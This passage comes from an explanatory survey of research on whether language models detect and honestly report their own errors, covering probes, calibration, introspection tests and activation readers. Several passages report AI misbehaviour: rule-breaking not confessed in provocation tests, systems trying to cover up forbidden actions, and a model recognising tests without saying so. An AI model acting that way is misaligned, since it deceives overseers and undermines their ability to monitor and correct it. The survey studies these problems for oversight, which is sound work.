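*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) addresses that question with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of the experiments used base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Each model tried each question 50 times, and a probe was trained to predict the share of correct attempts from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score correlated with accuracy at 0.80. A second probe predicted the rating the model gave when asked only how confident it was that it could solve the problem.

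The weights of the two probes were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs to give an honest rating but fails to use it.

As with the probes for Gemma's verdicts, perpendicular weights are weak evidence for this, because even two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar got stronger evidence by removing directions from the hidden states. After they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy, a probe for the rating kept 96–99% of its predictive power. When they instead removed ten directions that predicted the rating, the accuracy probe kept 72–96%. This suggests that whatever determined the rating was mostly separate from what predicted accuracy.

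Miao and Ungar also report that the model's hidden-state directions for confidence and accuracy align less when the prompt asks for a solution along with the rating. They found each direction by comparing average hidden states for high and low values. The cosine similarity between the two directions was up to 0.26 when the model only had to rate itself, but as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination". The name is questionable, because the change must come from the instructions. Their prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

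The researchers then used the accuracy probe to decide, for each question, how far to steer the rating up or down. The ECE on mathematics problems fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama and from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral. But they had trained the probe on correctness labels, and steering put the probe's estimate into the rating, so the method would work just as well if the model couldn't use that information itself. They also took both the probe readings and the ratings before the model attempted an answer, so the experiment concerns error prediction. A model could have this gap whether or not it detects mistakes it has already made.

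### Evidence that training rewarded confidence

Kumaran's and Zhao's papers both suggest that training may have taught models to give confident ratings, but neither tested this. In a rough comparison from Miao and Ungar, the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 88%, while the base version's averages were between 45% and 52% in their main experiment. But elsewhere in the paper, the base model's unsteered average on one of the same datasets is 19% instead of 49%, so small changes in the setup may matter a great deal. The assistant version may also be more accurate, which would justify some of the increase.

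If that training made these models overconfident, it did not remove their ability to give low confidence ratings. Applying a direction taken from the base version of Llama lowered the assistant version's average confidence from 88% to 11%.

How much doubt a model expresses also depends on the answer format. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories that left a question open, such as whether a pencil was in the blue box when it could also be in the red one. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these stories when it could use words like "might", in 27% when it could reply "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

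The researchers found 20 features, or recurring patterns of activity, that pushed the model toward words like "might". Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 errors in wording and 30 of 82 failures to reply "I don't know", but only 1 of 241 overconfident scores. The researchers describe certainty as the model's default, which a small set of features has to override. However, the prompt for a score was ambiguous, because a model could reasonably give a 5 if it was certain that the story did not settle the question. The stories also tested whether the model recognized missing evidence rather than its own mistakes.

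Reinforcement learning can't easily correct a model's habit of giving high confidence ratings, because it can only reward ratings the model produces. A model that states 95% almost every time will rarely try a lower number, so it will rarely learn that a lower one would have been better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore proposes first teaching the model a wider range of ratings from examples, then using reinforcement learning.

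### Teaching a model to state its success rate

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to close the gap in Gemma 3 4B with a preregistered fine-tuning experiment. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli set a target confidence for each question based on how many of the ten answers were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, then trained the model to give its most common answer followed by that target.

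Under the plan, the model was trained only on the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. The target confidence was high for nearly all of these, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question. The registered experiment failed: on new trivia questions, the AUROC of the model's ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the targets shuffled among the questions scored 0.501, so the gain did not come from practice at writing percentages. The model in effect learned to sort its answers into two groups. It rated about half of them at 95%, and 77% of those were right. It rated the other half at 5%, and 22% of those were right.

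The gain came with a drop in trivia accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. Accuracy fell by about the same amount in the failed version, which left out questions the model usually got wrong, so training on wrong answers probably did not cause the drop. The successful version was an exploratory change made after the planned one failed, and its result comes from a single training run with one small model.

The method is called self-consistency, but its targets depended on an answer key. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times is perfectly consistent, yet its target here would be 5%. This also explains why the number of correct attempts out of ten predicted, with an AUROC of 0.999, whether the model's usual answer was right. The fine-tuned model was learning to predict its correctness, and consistency mattered only indirectly. In *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation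 and Calibration*, Ni, Bi and colleagues separate the two by first training a model to express how consistent its answers are, then calibrating that confidence in a second stage.

Nothing in Cacioli's result requires the model to consult an internal error signal. Before fine-tuning, a probe on its last layer already scored 0.805, so the information for better ratings was there. But 85% of the training questions were ones that the model always got right or always got wrong, and Cacioli acknowledges that it may have learned surface features that distinguish the two kinds. The weak transfer to other material points the same way. On multiple-choice exam questions, the AUROC of the ratings rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. (Accuracy there jumped from 54% to 77%, but the format of the answers changed too, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.)

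Ratings can become more accurate while becoming worse reports of the model's internal state. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that calibrating models to factual correctness can reduce how well their wording matches their internal uncertainty. If a model favors one answer but has learned that it usually gets such questions wrong, a low rating helps the user but may misdescribe the state that produced the answer.

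### Teaching models to say whether they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small models to judge their own knowledge of trivia. A model answered a question in one conversation and, in a separate one, said yes or no when asked whether it knew the answer. It could not see its answer when judging itself, so this was again a form of error prediction.

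The researchers did not use the usual gradient-based training. At each round they created many copies of the model, added random noise to the weights of each copy, scored the copies on both tasks, and moved the original weights toward the noise that had worked best:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

Here θ stands for the weights, εᵢ is the noise added to copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score relative to the others, N is the number of copies, and α sets the size of the change. A copy earned one point for a correct answer and one for correctly judging whether it knew the answer. If only the judgment had been rewarded, a model could have earned every point by answering everything wrongly and truthfully saying that it knew nothing.

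| Model | d′ before | d′ after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 |

On the same test, without this training, GPT-5.2 scored 0.94, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.68.

A d′ of about 1 still allows many mistakes. According to the published rates, before training Qwen2.5-3B said it knew the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, those figures were 71% and 31%. The model had become much better at separating the two, but also more likely to say it knew the answer overall.

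Park and colleagues ran two tests of whether the models had learned something more general than how to respond to one prompt. In the first, a single prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. The models had not been trained on this, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model chose correctly between answering and declining 78% of the time, up from 60%. The skill carried over to a different form of report, though the questions were still trivia.

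The second test used facts that could not have been in the original training data. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, then used only real trivia to train it to judge its knowledge. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the model refers to its internal states, since familiarity with famous names could not help.

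The published numbers make this result much weaker. After training, the model answered 51.09% of the fictional questions correctly, and its judgments of whether it knew the answer were right 48.97% of the time. Always saying it didn't know would have been right 48.91% of the time, so the model must have said "no" to almost everything, and the d′ of 0.65 depends on a tiny share of "yes" answers. Familiarity could also explain the result. The model had seen the taught questions during fine-tuning, so it could have recognized a question without checking whether it could recall the answer. That would be a form of access to its own state, because an outsider who didn't know the training data couldn't do the same, but the model would be detecting familiarity rather than an error.

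Most of the improvement came from a small part of the change to the weights. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, applying only the largest 10% of the changes raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.75. We would expect this if the model already had the information and only had to connect it to the report. But a simple rule, such as saying "no" when the subject is obscure, might not need a large change either.

The trivia results lack a control like Ashuach and colleagues' comparison with another model. If a second model could learn to predict the first model's errors as well as the first model's own judgments do, a rule about the questions would be enough to explain the gain.

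### Teaching a model to confess

In work published in December 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model, to write a confession after answering. This was a separate account of whether the model had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. The confession was rewarded only for honesty, and that reward was kept separate from the reward for the answer, so admitting to cheating on a task did not reduce the model's reward for the answer.

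When the model misbehaved, it often confessed, and training made its confessions modestly more honest. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, it broke the rules and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Those cases include ones in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations it failed to confess was higher than 4.4%.

Confessions address the explanation that training rewards confident wording, because they reward an accurate report separately from a good-looking answer. The modest improvement suggests that this separation helps. But many of the failures were actions, such as exploiting a flaw in a test or ignoring an instruction, that a model can find by rereading what it wrote, without a hidden error signal. Another model with the same transcript might write an equally good confession.

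An unnoticed slip in reasoning is a harder case. If a model multiplies by 30 instead of 7 and repeats the mistake when it checks its work, it can honestly report that it followed every instruction. Rewarding honesty can get a model to report an error it has already identified, but if only a probe can detect the error, training would also have to teach the model to use the signal the probe reads when it confesses. Researchers could test this by checking whether training improves confessions more for errors that a probe flags than for equally difficult errors that it misses.

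## Whether a readable error signal amounts to awareness or dishonesty

A model can honestly confess only the errors it is aware of. When Yuan and colleagues write that a model "knows it is wrong but does not say so", they infer this awareness from a probe. The inference needs several premises:

1. A probe can separate the model's wrong outputs from its right ones by their hidden states.
2. The probe reads something about the particular output, and not only about the question.
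3. What it reads is a response to the mistake, so it was not there beforehand.
4. The model treats it as a sign of error, for example by rechecking its work or lowering its confidence.
5. A state that the model uses in this way amounts to awareness.

The evidence is weaker for the premises after the first. Probes separate wrong outputs from right ones on many tasks, at least in open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They are much worse at comparing two answers to the same question, where Yuan and colleagues' probe loses most of its advantage. On Kirin's logic puzzles, a classifier based on word frequencies did as well as the probe. The clearest response to a mistake already made is the "regretful" pattern that Ye and colleagues found in small models they had trained from scratch, but about 40% of mistakes did not show it. The best evidence that a model uses such information comes from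 Gemma 3 27B, whose confidence ratings changed when researchers altered its hidden state just after the answer. The last premise depends on what "awareness" means, so experiments alone cannot settle it.

These findings also concern different signals, and the argument works only if the first four premises are true of the same one. Gemma uses its post-answer state to rate its confidence, but in a newer Gemma model a probe on that state predicted correctness only weakly. Yuan and colleagues' probe predicted correctness much better, but they did not report whether changing the hidden state along the probe's direction affected the model's confidence. A convincing experiment would show that a single signal appears only after a mistake and that removing it makes the model recheck its work less often.

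### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The research on human errors makes the step from signal to awareness look natural, because each stage seems to have a counterpart in a language model:

| | People | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early signal | ERN, within about 100 ms of the error | Pattern that a probe reads from hidden states |
| Later evaluation | Pe, and awareness of the error | Post-answer state, and the verdict when the model checks its answer |
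| Report | Button press | Stated confidence |

The ERN follows an error, while many of the signals that probes read are present before any mistake. In David's experiment, a probe could predict failure after four tokens of reasoning. That is more like the feeling of not knowing a quiz answer, which a person can have before saying anything, than like an ERN. Researchers can also mistake the source of such feelings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites the psychologist Asher Koriat, who argued that people's judgments of how well they have memorized something can rest on cues such as familiarity instead of access to the memory itself.

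Researchers also find the two signals in different ways. They find an ERN by comparing average voltages at a few electrodes, but they find a model's error signal by fitting a probe's thousands of weights to labels that the model never sees. Knowledge that seems to come from the model can therefore come from the labels. Suppose a model tends to name a country's largest city when asked for the capital, and its hidden states differ slightly when it does. A probe can learn from the labels that this difference often goes with a wrong answer. The model itself may never have learned that connection, much as a blood sample can reveal an illness that the patient has not noticed.

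*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026), a study of a different kind of impairment, shows how misleading a probe can be. Its title refers to a neurological condition in which patients do not recognize their own impairments. The researchers tested whether four open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could recognize their own quantization. Quantization saves memory by storing a model's weights less precisely, with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16, and it can make the model worse.

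When the researchers asked the models whether they were quantized, the 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit versions showed no consistent pattern. Yet a probe on the hidden states distinguished the three versions almost perfectly through the early and middle layers. The text the models wrote contained almost no sign of which version had written it. When the 16-bit model read that text, a probe on its hidden states identified the version that wrote it slightly less than 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

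The probe had access to hidden states from all three versions, while a 4-bit model only ever has its own. Without a full-precision state for comparison, the model may not register its own state as unusual, so the probe's success doesn't show that the models held this information about themselves and could not express it. Error signals are a better candidate for self-knowledge, because the same model produces both right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers could teach a model which of its states tend to precede a failure. That might be one reason Zhang and colleagues found a stronger signal in models trained for long reasoning.

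Researchers can also return a model to an earlier state, which they cannot do with a person. A student in the eye-movement experiment might have been briefly aware of an error and forgotten it before the cross appeared. Forgetting cannot explain a model's missing report, because the same text reproduces essentially the same hidden states, and a researcher can ask for a rating in one copy of the conversation and a verdict in another without either affecting the other.

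Researchers can ask a model about the same answer repeatedly, but its reports may disagree, as Gemma's ratings of the same answers did under two prompts. If researchers relied on a single response, as most studies of people do, they could classify a model as aware of an error under one prompt and unaware of it under another.

### What tests of introspection require

Introspection here means reporting on one's own internal states by accessing them in some way. Singh and colleagues argue that a test of introspection has to establish both privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access means that the report depends on internal states and nobody could produce it from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess".

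The second condition is needed because everything a language model does depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its hidden states to do it, but nobody would call that introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the distinction to the one between an ordinary computer program, which uses the values in its memory, and a "reflective" program, which can also obtain a description of those values and act on that description.

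Singh and colleagues first reexamined an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025), who derived labels from a direction in a model's hidden states and tested whether the model could learn to predict them from examples in its prompt. Llama 3.1 8B predicted the labels well for short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable acts, but the labels mostly followed the meaning of the sentences, so a careful reader could have predicted them too. Singh and colleagues then shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction, which broke its link with meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

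A simple classifier on the raw word vectors, before the model's layers process them, did at least as well as the model on labels from the main direction of variation in the hidden states. So the model's original success did not require privileged access. Its failure with shuffled labels is weaker evidence that it lacks access, since an arbitrary direction may just be hard to learn from examples.

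Jack Lindsey of Anthropic designed a test in 2025 that rules out this shortcut by changing the hidden states directly. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the researcher steers the model with a vector that represents a concept. The researcher tells the model that such a planted "thought" will be present on some trials and absent on others, and asks what it notices. The words are the same in both kinds of trial, so the model can detect the planted thought only through its hidden states. Claude models detected some of the planted thoughts and rarely reported one that was absent.

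Singh and colleagues accept that this establishes privileged access, but they question what the models detected. In Lindsey's trials, "someone injected a thought" and "my current state is unusual" are always true together. They therefore added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but they injected nothing into its hidden states. When Gemma 3 27B could report only an injection or nothing, it reported an injection in none of the control trials, 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, and 48.5% of the trials with the manipulated prompt.

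They then gave models a third option, to report that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

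After a real injection, Llama chose the two kinds of interference almost equally often. Singh and colleagues conclude that its reports reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. Llama may also have a slight ability to tell the two kinds apart. It reported an injected thought more than twice as often after a real injection as after a manipulated prompt, largely because it reported interference of any kind more often after injections (78% of the time against 45%). But when it did report interference, it named injection in 52% of cases after a real injection and 38% after a manipulated prompt. This small difference may not mean much, because the results varied widely from one concept to another.

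The added trials also have limits. They give a model only two options, neither of which is correct for a manipulated prompt, and a prompt about an obsession does make the concept prominent in the model's hidden states. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without being able to tell where they came from, and that a model could pass their test without any second-order computation. They could not test the Claude model from the original experiment because only Anthropic has access to it.

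A model may not need to identify the source of an irregularity to be aware of an error. People in Dumsky and colleagues' experiment could tell that a response was wrong without knowing which one was right, and a vague sense that something is wrong could be enough to make a model recheck a calculation. The larger problem is that an injected concept is a disturbance from outside. A model that multiplies by 30 instead of 7 is processing text in its usual way, and its hidden states may not be irregular. Detecting injected concepts is therefore only weak evidence that a model can detect its own mistakes.

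Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested ordinary reports, without altering the models. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and pairs of sentences that differed in one grammatical respect. A model's direct preference between two sentences is

Δ_direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability the model gives to each sentence. Its reported preference, Δ_meta, comes from asking which sentence is better, or whether each one is acceptable. If model A introspects, its reported preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a very similar model B, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

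Song and colleagues analyzed 294 pairs on which the models did not nearly all agree. How well one model's reports matched another's probabilities depended on how similar the two models were, and a model had no extra advantage in predicting itself. The models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences well using either reports or probabilities, but the two agreed only weakly with each other (about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

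The control is strong, but the questions were about English, not the model. A model that correctly judges a sentence ungrammatical has answered well, even if it would have given that sentence a high probability. So the match may be weak partly because the models answered the question they were given. Ashuach and colleagues found a small amount of private information about factual errors in hidden states. The two studies tested different tasks, but together they are compatible with models having private information that doesn't reach their reports.

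The best positive results come from models that researchers trained to report on themselves. Singh and colleagues single out an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave different random weights to features of, say, an apartment, and the training examples never stated those weights. When asked for the weights in a separate conversation, the models gave answers that correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that drove their choices. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for kinds of choice that the new training had not covered.

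The models could not have inferred random weights from general knowledge, and they could not see their earlier choices. But a preference is a lasting trait, and a model may store facts about its traits and look them up, whereas a slip in a calculation is a single event. A model could learn that it often fails at multi-step arithmetic, and report this accurately, without detecting any particular error.

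### Whether models have metacognition at all

Metacognition is the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models "lack metacognition entirely". In their view, nothing inside a model monitors its uncertainty or the likelihood of an error, so a phrase such as "I'm not sure" doesn't report an internal assessment. They add that a model, unlike a person, can't suspend judgment because it must always produce a next token.

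Experiments contradict part of this. Changing Gemma's post-answer state changes its confidence ratings, so the ratings depend on something inside the model besides common patterns in language. A model that has to produce a token can also decline to answer, because the token can be the start of "I don't know". GPT-4o often abstained when it had that option, mostly when its confidence was low.

These results don't refute a more basic part of the argument. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that a model separates likely continuations from unlikely ones, not true from false. If so, any internal monitor would be weakest where the likely answer is false. That fits Tan and colleagues' finding that probes did worse on errors a model repeats every time, although they still scored well above chance.

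On a functional view, awareness depends on whether the system monitors itself and acts on the result. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes metacognition as a loop of monitoring, such as judging one's uncertainty, and control, such as changing strategy or effort in response. Gemma has a limited form of both. It evaluates its answer after giving it, and a direction linked to its confidence affects whether it abstains. The survey also reports that metacognition has no clear definition for language models. Many papers use the word for any prompt that makes a model reflect on and revise its output. Some studies find behavior that resembles metacognition, while others conclude that models are far from judging their own answers well.

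Singh and colleagues want more than monitoring and control. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the magnitude of a hidden state passes a threshold. It could be very accurate, and on a functional view it would be a crude monitor, but they see no reason to call it introspection. They list three properties that would count as stronger evidence, and it is possible to compare error signals with each of them:

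- The signal should generalize to other cases of what it supposedly represents. Error probes often fail here. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics probes, for example, were close to chance on science questions.
- Later processes should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to hedge. Gemma's post-answer state comes closest to this.
- It should follow the thing itself and not just a cue that usually accompanies it. For errors, this means that the signal should still work when difficulty and visible text are the same for right and wrong answers, and few signals have passed that test.

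The strong standard may also be too strict for people. Singh and colleagues note that some philosophers, such as Peter Carruthers, think people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If so, a model that rereads its solution and concludes that it is wrong has the same sort of self-knowledge as a typist who finds a mistake by looking at the screen. Another model given the same text might then know just as much about the error. None of these standards covers whether a model feels anything when it makes a mistake, and the experiments do not test that.

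### Three reasons for a missing report

When a model states high confidence in a wrong answer, its hidden states may contain no signal of the error. They may contain a signal that the computation behind the report does not receive. Or that computation may have the information, and the model misstates it. The three call for different remedies, which also gives researchers a way to tell them apart:

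| | Inside the model | What would improve the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No signal | Nothing marks the answer as wrong | Better knowledge or reasoning |
| Blocked signal | Something marks the answer as wrong, but the report doesn't draw on it | Moving the signal, a different prompt, or training |
| Misstatement | The report draws on the information and contradicts it | Removing the reason to misstate it |

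Some of the roughly 900 wrong answers that Gemma endorsed and then kept probably belong in the first row, since nothing indicates that it registered them as errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues provide the best example of a blocked signal. Their small model detected far more errors once they moved the correct sum to a layer where its check could use it.

Successfully training a model to report a signal does not prove that the signal was merely blocked from its reports before. After finding that models failed to report their own quantization, Izawa and colleagues trained a small set of added weights on all three versions together. Within about 600 steps, the models could usually report how many bits their weights had, but they failed on quantization methods left out of the training. They had learned to match particular internal patterns to labels, not to recognize quantization in general. Training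 a model to report its errors could fail in the same way.

Misstatement is the hardest to establish. In the "answer thrashing" transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 gave a final answer that it had already called a mistake in its reasoning, so it did not hide what it had found. A clearer case would be a model that wrote in its private reasoning that an answer was wrong, avoided relying on that answer later, and told the user it was certain. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) mentions related cases in which Claude and other systems tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. A system must use information about what it did to cover it up, but a model that overlooks an arithmetic slip may have no such information.

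On the usual account, lying means asserting something you believe is false, normally to make someone else believe it. Only a misstatement can meet that definition. If the error signal is missing or blocked, a rating of 5 out of 5 may be badly wrong, but like a person's sincere mistake, it is not a lie. Even a misstatement is a lie only if the model has something like beliefs and intentions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that models form beliefs at all, and if they are right, no model can lie.

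The opposing view is that we should judge a system by all the information it holds. Yuan and colleagues' measure of concealment does this by comparing what a probe can read with what the model states, regardless of why they differ. There is a good practical case for this view, because the user receives the same misleading number whatever the cause. A model also has no obvious boundary between the part that holds information and the part that produces its statements. And if only accessible information counted, a developer could make a model count as honest by training it so that its uncertainty never affected its reports. A US appeals court addressed a similar problem with companies in 1987, when it held that a bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, so the bank could not escape liability by dividing the information among them.

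It is hard to say what a model "holds". The labels used to train a probe add information, and with enough of them researchers can extract a great deal that the model may never use. It seems wrong to call a 4-bit model dishonest for saying it doesn't know its own precision, even though a probe can read the answer almost perfectly. One could instead say that a model holds only information it can already use for some other purpose. The doubts that led Gemma to change some of the answers it had endorsed would then count, but the quantization fingerprint would not. It is unclear from the evidence so far whether Yuan and colleagues' signal would count.

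### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced that the spec had been reorganized around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

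Being truthful about what the model does is the easiest of these to apply to errors. A model that skipped an instruction can find the omission by rereading its work, which is largely what confession training rewards. The word "knows" is harder to apply because its scope is unclear. If it covers only what the model can use in its report, a confident rating of the cow solution may break no rule. If it covers everything a probe can read, many models routinely fail the standard and cannot comply without further training.

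OpenAI tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec and found that overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with improvements in honesty and transparency. Behavioral tests like this can show that a model expresses doubt more appropriately, but not whether an overconfident model lacked an error signal or had one that was blocked, because its answer would look the same in both cases.

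Anthropic's corresponding document for its Claude models is a constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's values as rules of action and contrasts them with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic also asks Claude not to express more or less confidence than it has.

That request assumes that a model has a single level of confidence for its words to match, but the experiments suggest that it may have several. On hard science questions, Gemma 4 31B gave almost all its answers the top confidence rating, although the probability it gave to its chosen option separated right from wrong answers fairly well. The ratings misreport the model's confidence if confidence means that probability, but they are more accurate if it means readiness to stand by an answer.

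A developer could avoid this problem by requiring only that a model's stated confidence match its success rate, which would not require introspection. But a model can meet that standard with ratings that don't show which of its answers are wrong.

Developers are also responsible for what they tell people about these ratings. A company that knows its model's confidence ratings barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but still presents them as a guide to reliability, misleads its users even if the model has not lied.

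### Reading activations instead of asking

If a model's reports leave out what its hidden states contain, developers could read the hidden states directly. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team considers this increasingly urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model makes a mistake in a step it never writes down, nobody can find that step by reading the text.

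A probe answers only the question its makers trained it on. A newer method produces descriptions in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of a language model. One, the verbalizer (AV), turns a hidden state into a text description. The other, the reconstructor (AR), tries to recover the hidden state from that description alone:

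ĥ = AR(AV(h))

Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction ĥ close to the original state h, so the description has to carry information about h. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Anthropic used them to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model appeared to recognize that it was being tested but did not mention it. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

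A method like this might also reveal unreported errors, but its descriptions could omit an error signal or introduce one. Training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and if the error signal is a tiny part of a hidden state, a description that leaves it out might still allow a good reconstruction. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so if a hidden state contains the numbers in a wrong calculation, the verbalizer might detect the mistake itself and describe it as one the original model had detected. Sun and colleagues had to rule out a similar possibility by testing whether their probe had learned to add.

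Any reader of activations also becomes less useful as errors become rarer. Take the judge from the beginning, which flags 84% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, and suppose it reads 1,000 answers from each of two models:

| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 420 | 80 | 84% |
| 5% | 42 | 152 | 22% |

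The judge is equally good in both cases, but nearly four out of five of its flags are false alarms for the more accurate model. Many experiments on error probes use problems that the model gets wrong a third or half the time, so their results can make a probe seem more useful than it would be for a model that is usually right.

Lindsey writes in a December 2026 update that Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to support its production monitors. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Users of closed commercial systems can rely on an activation reader instead of the model's own report only if the developer runs the reader and shares the results.
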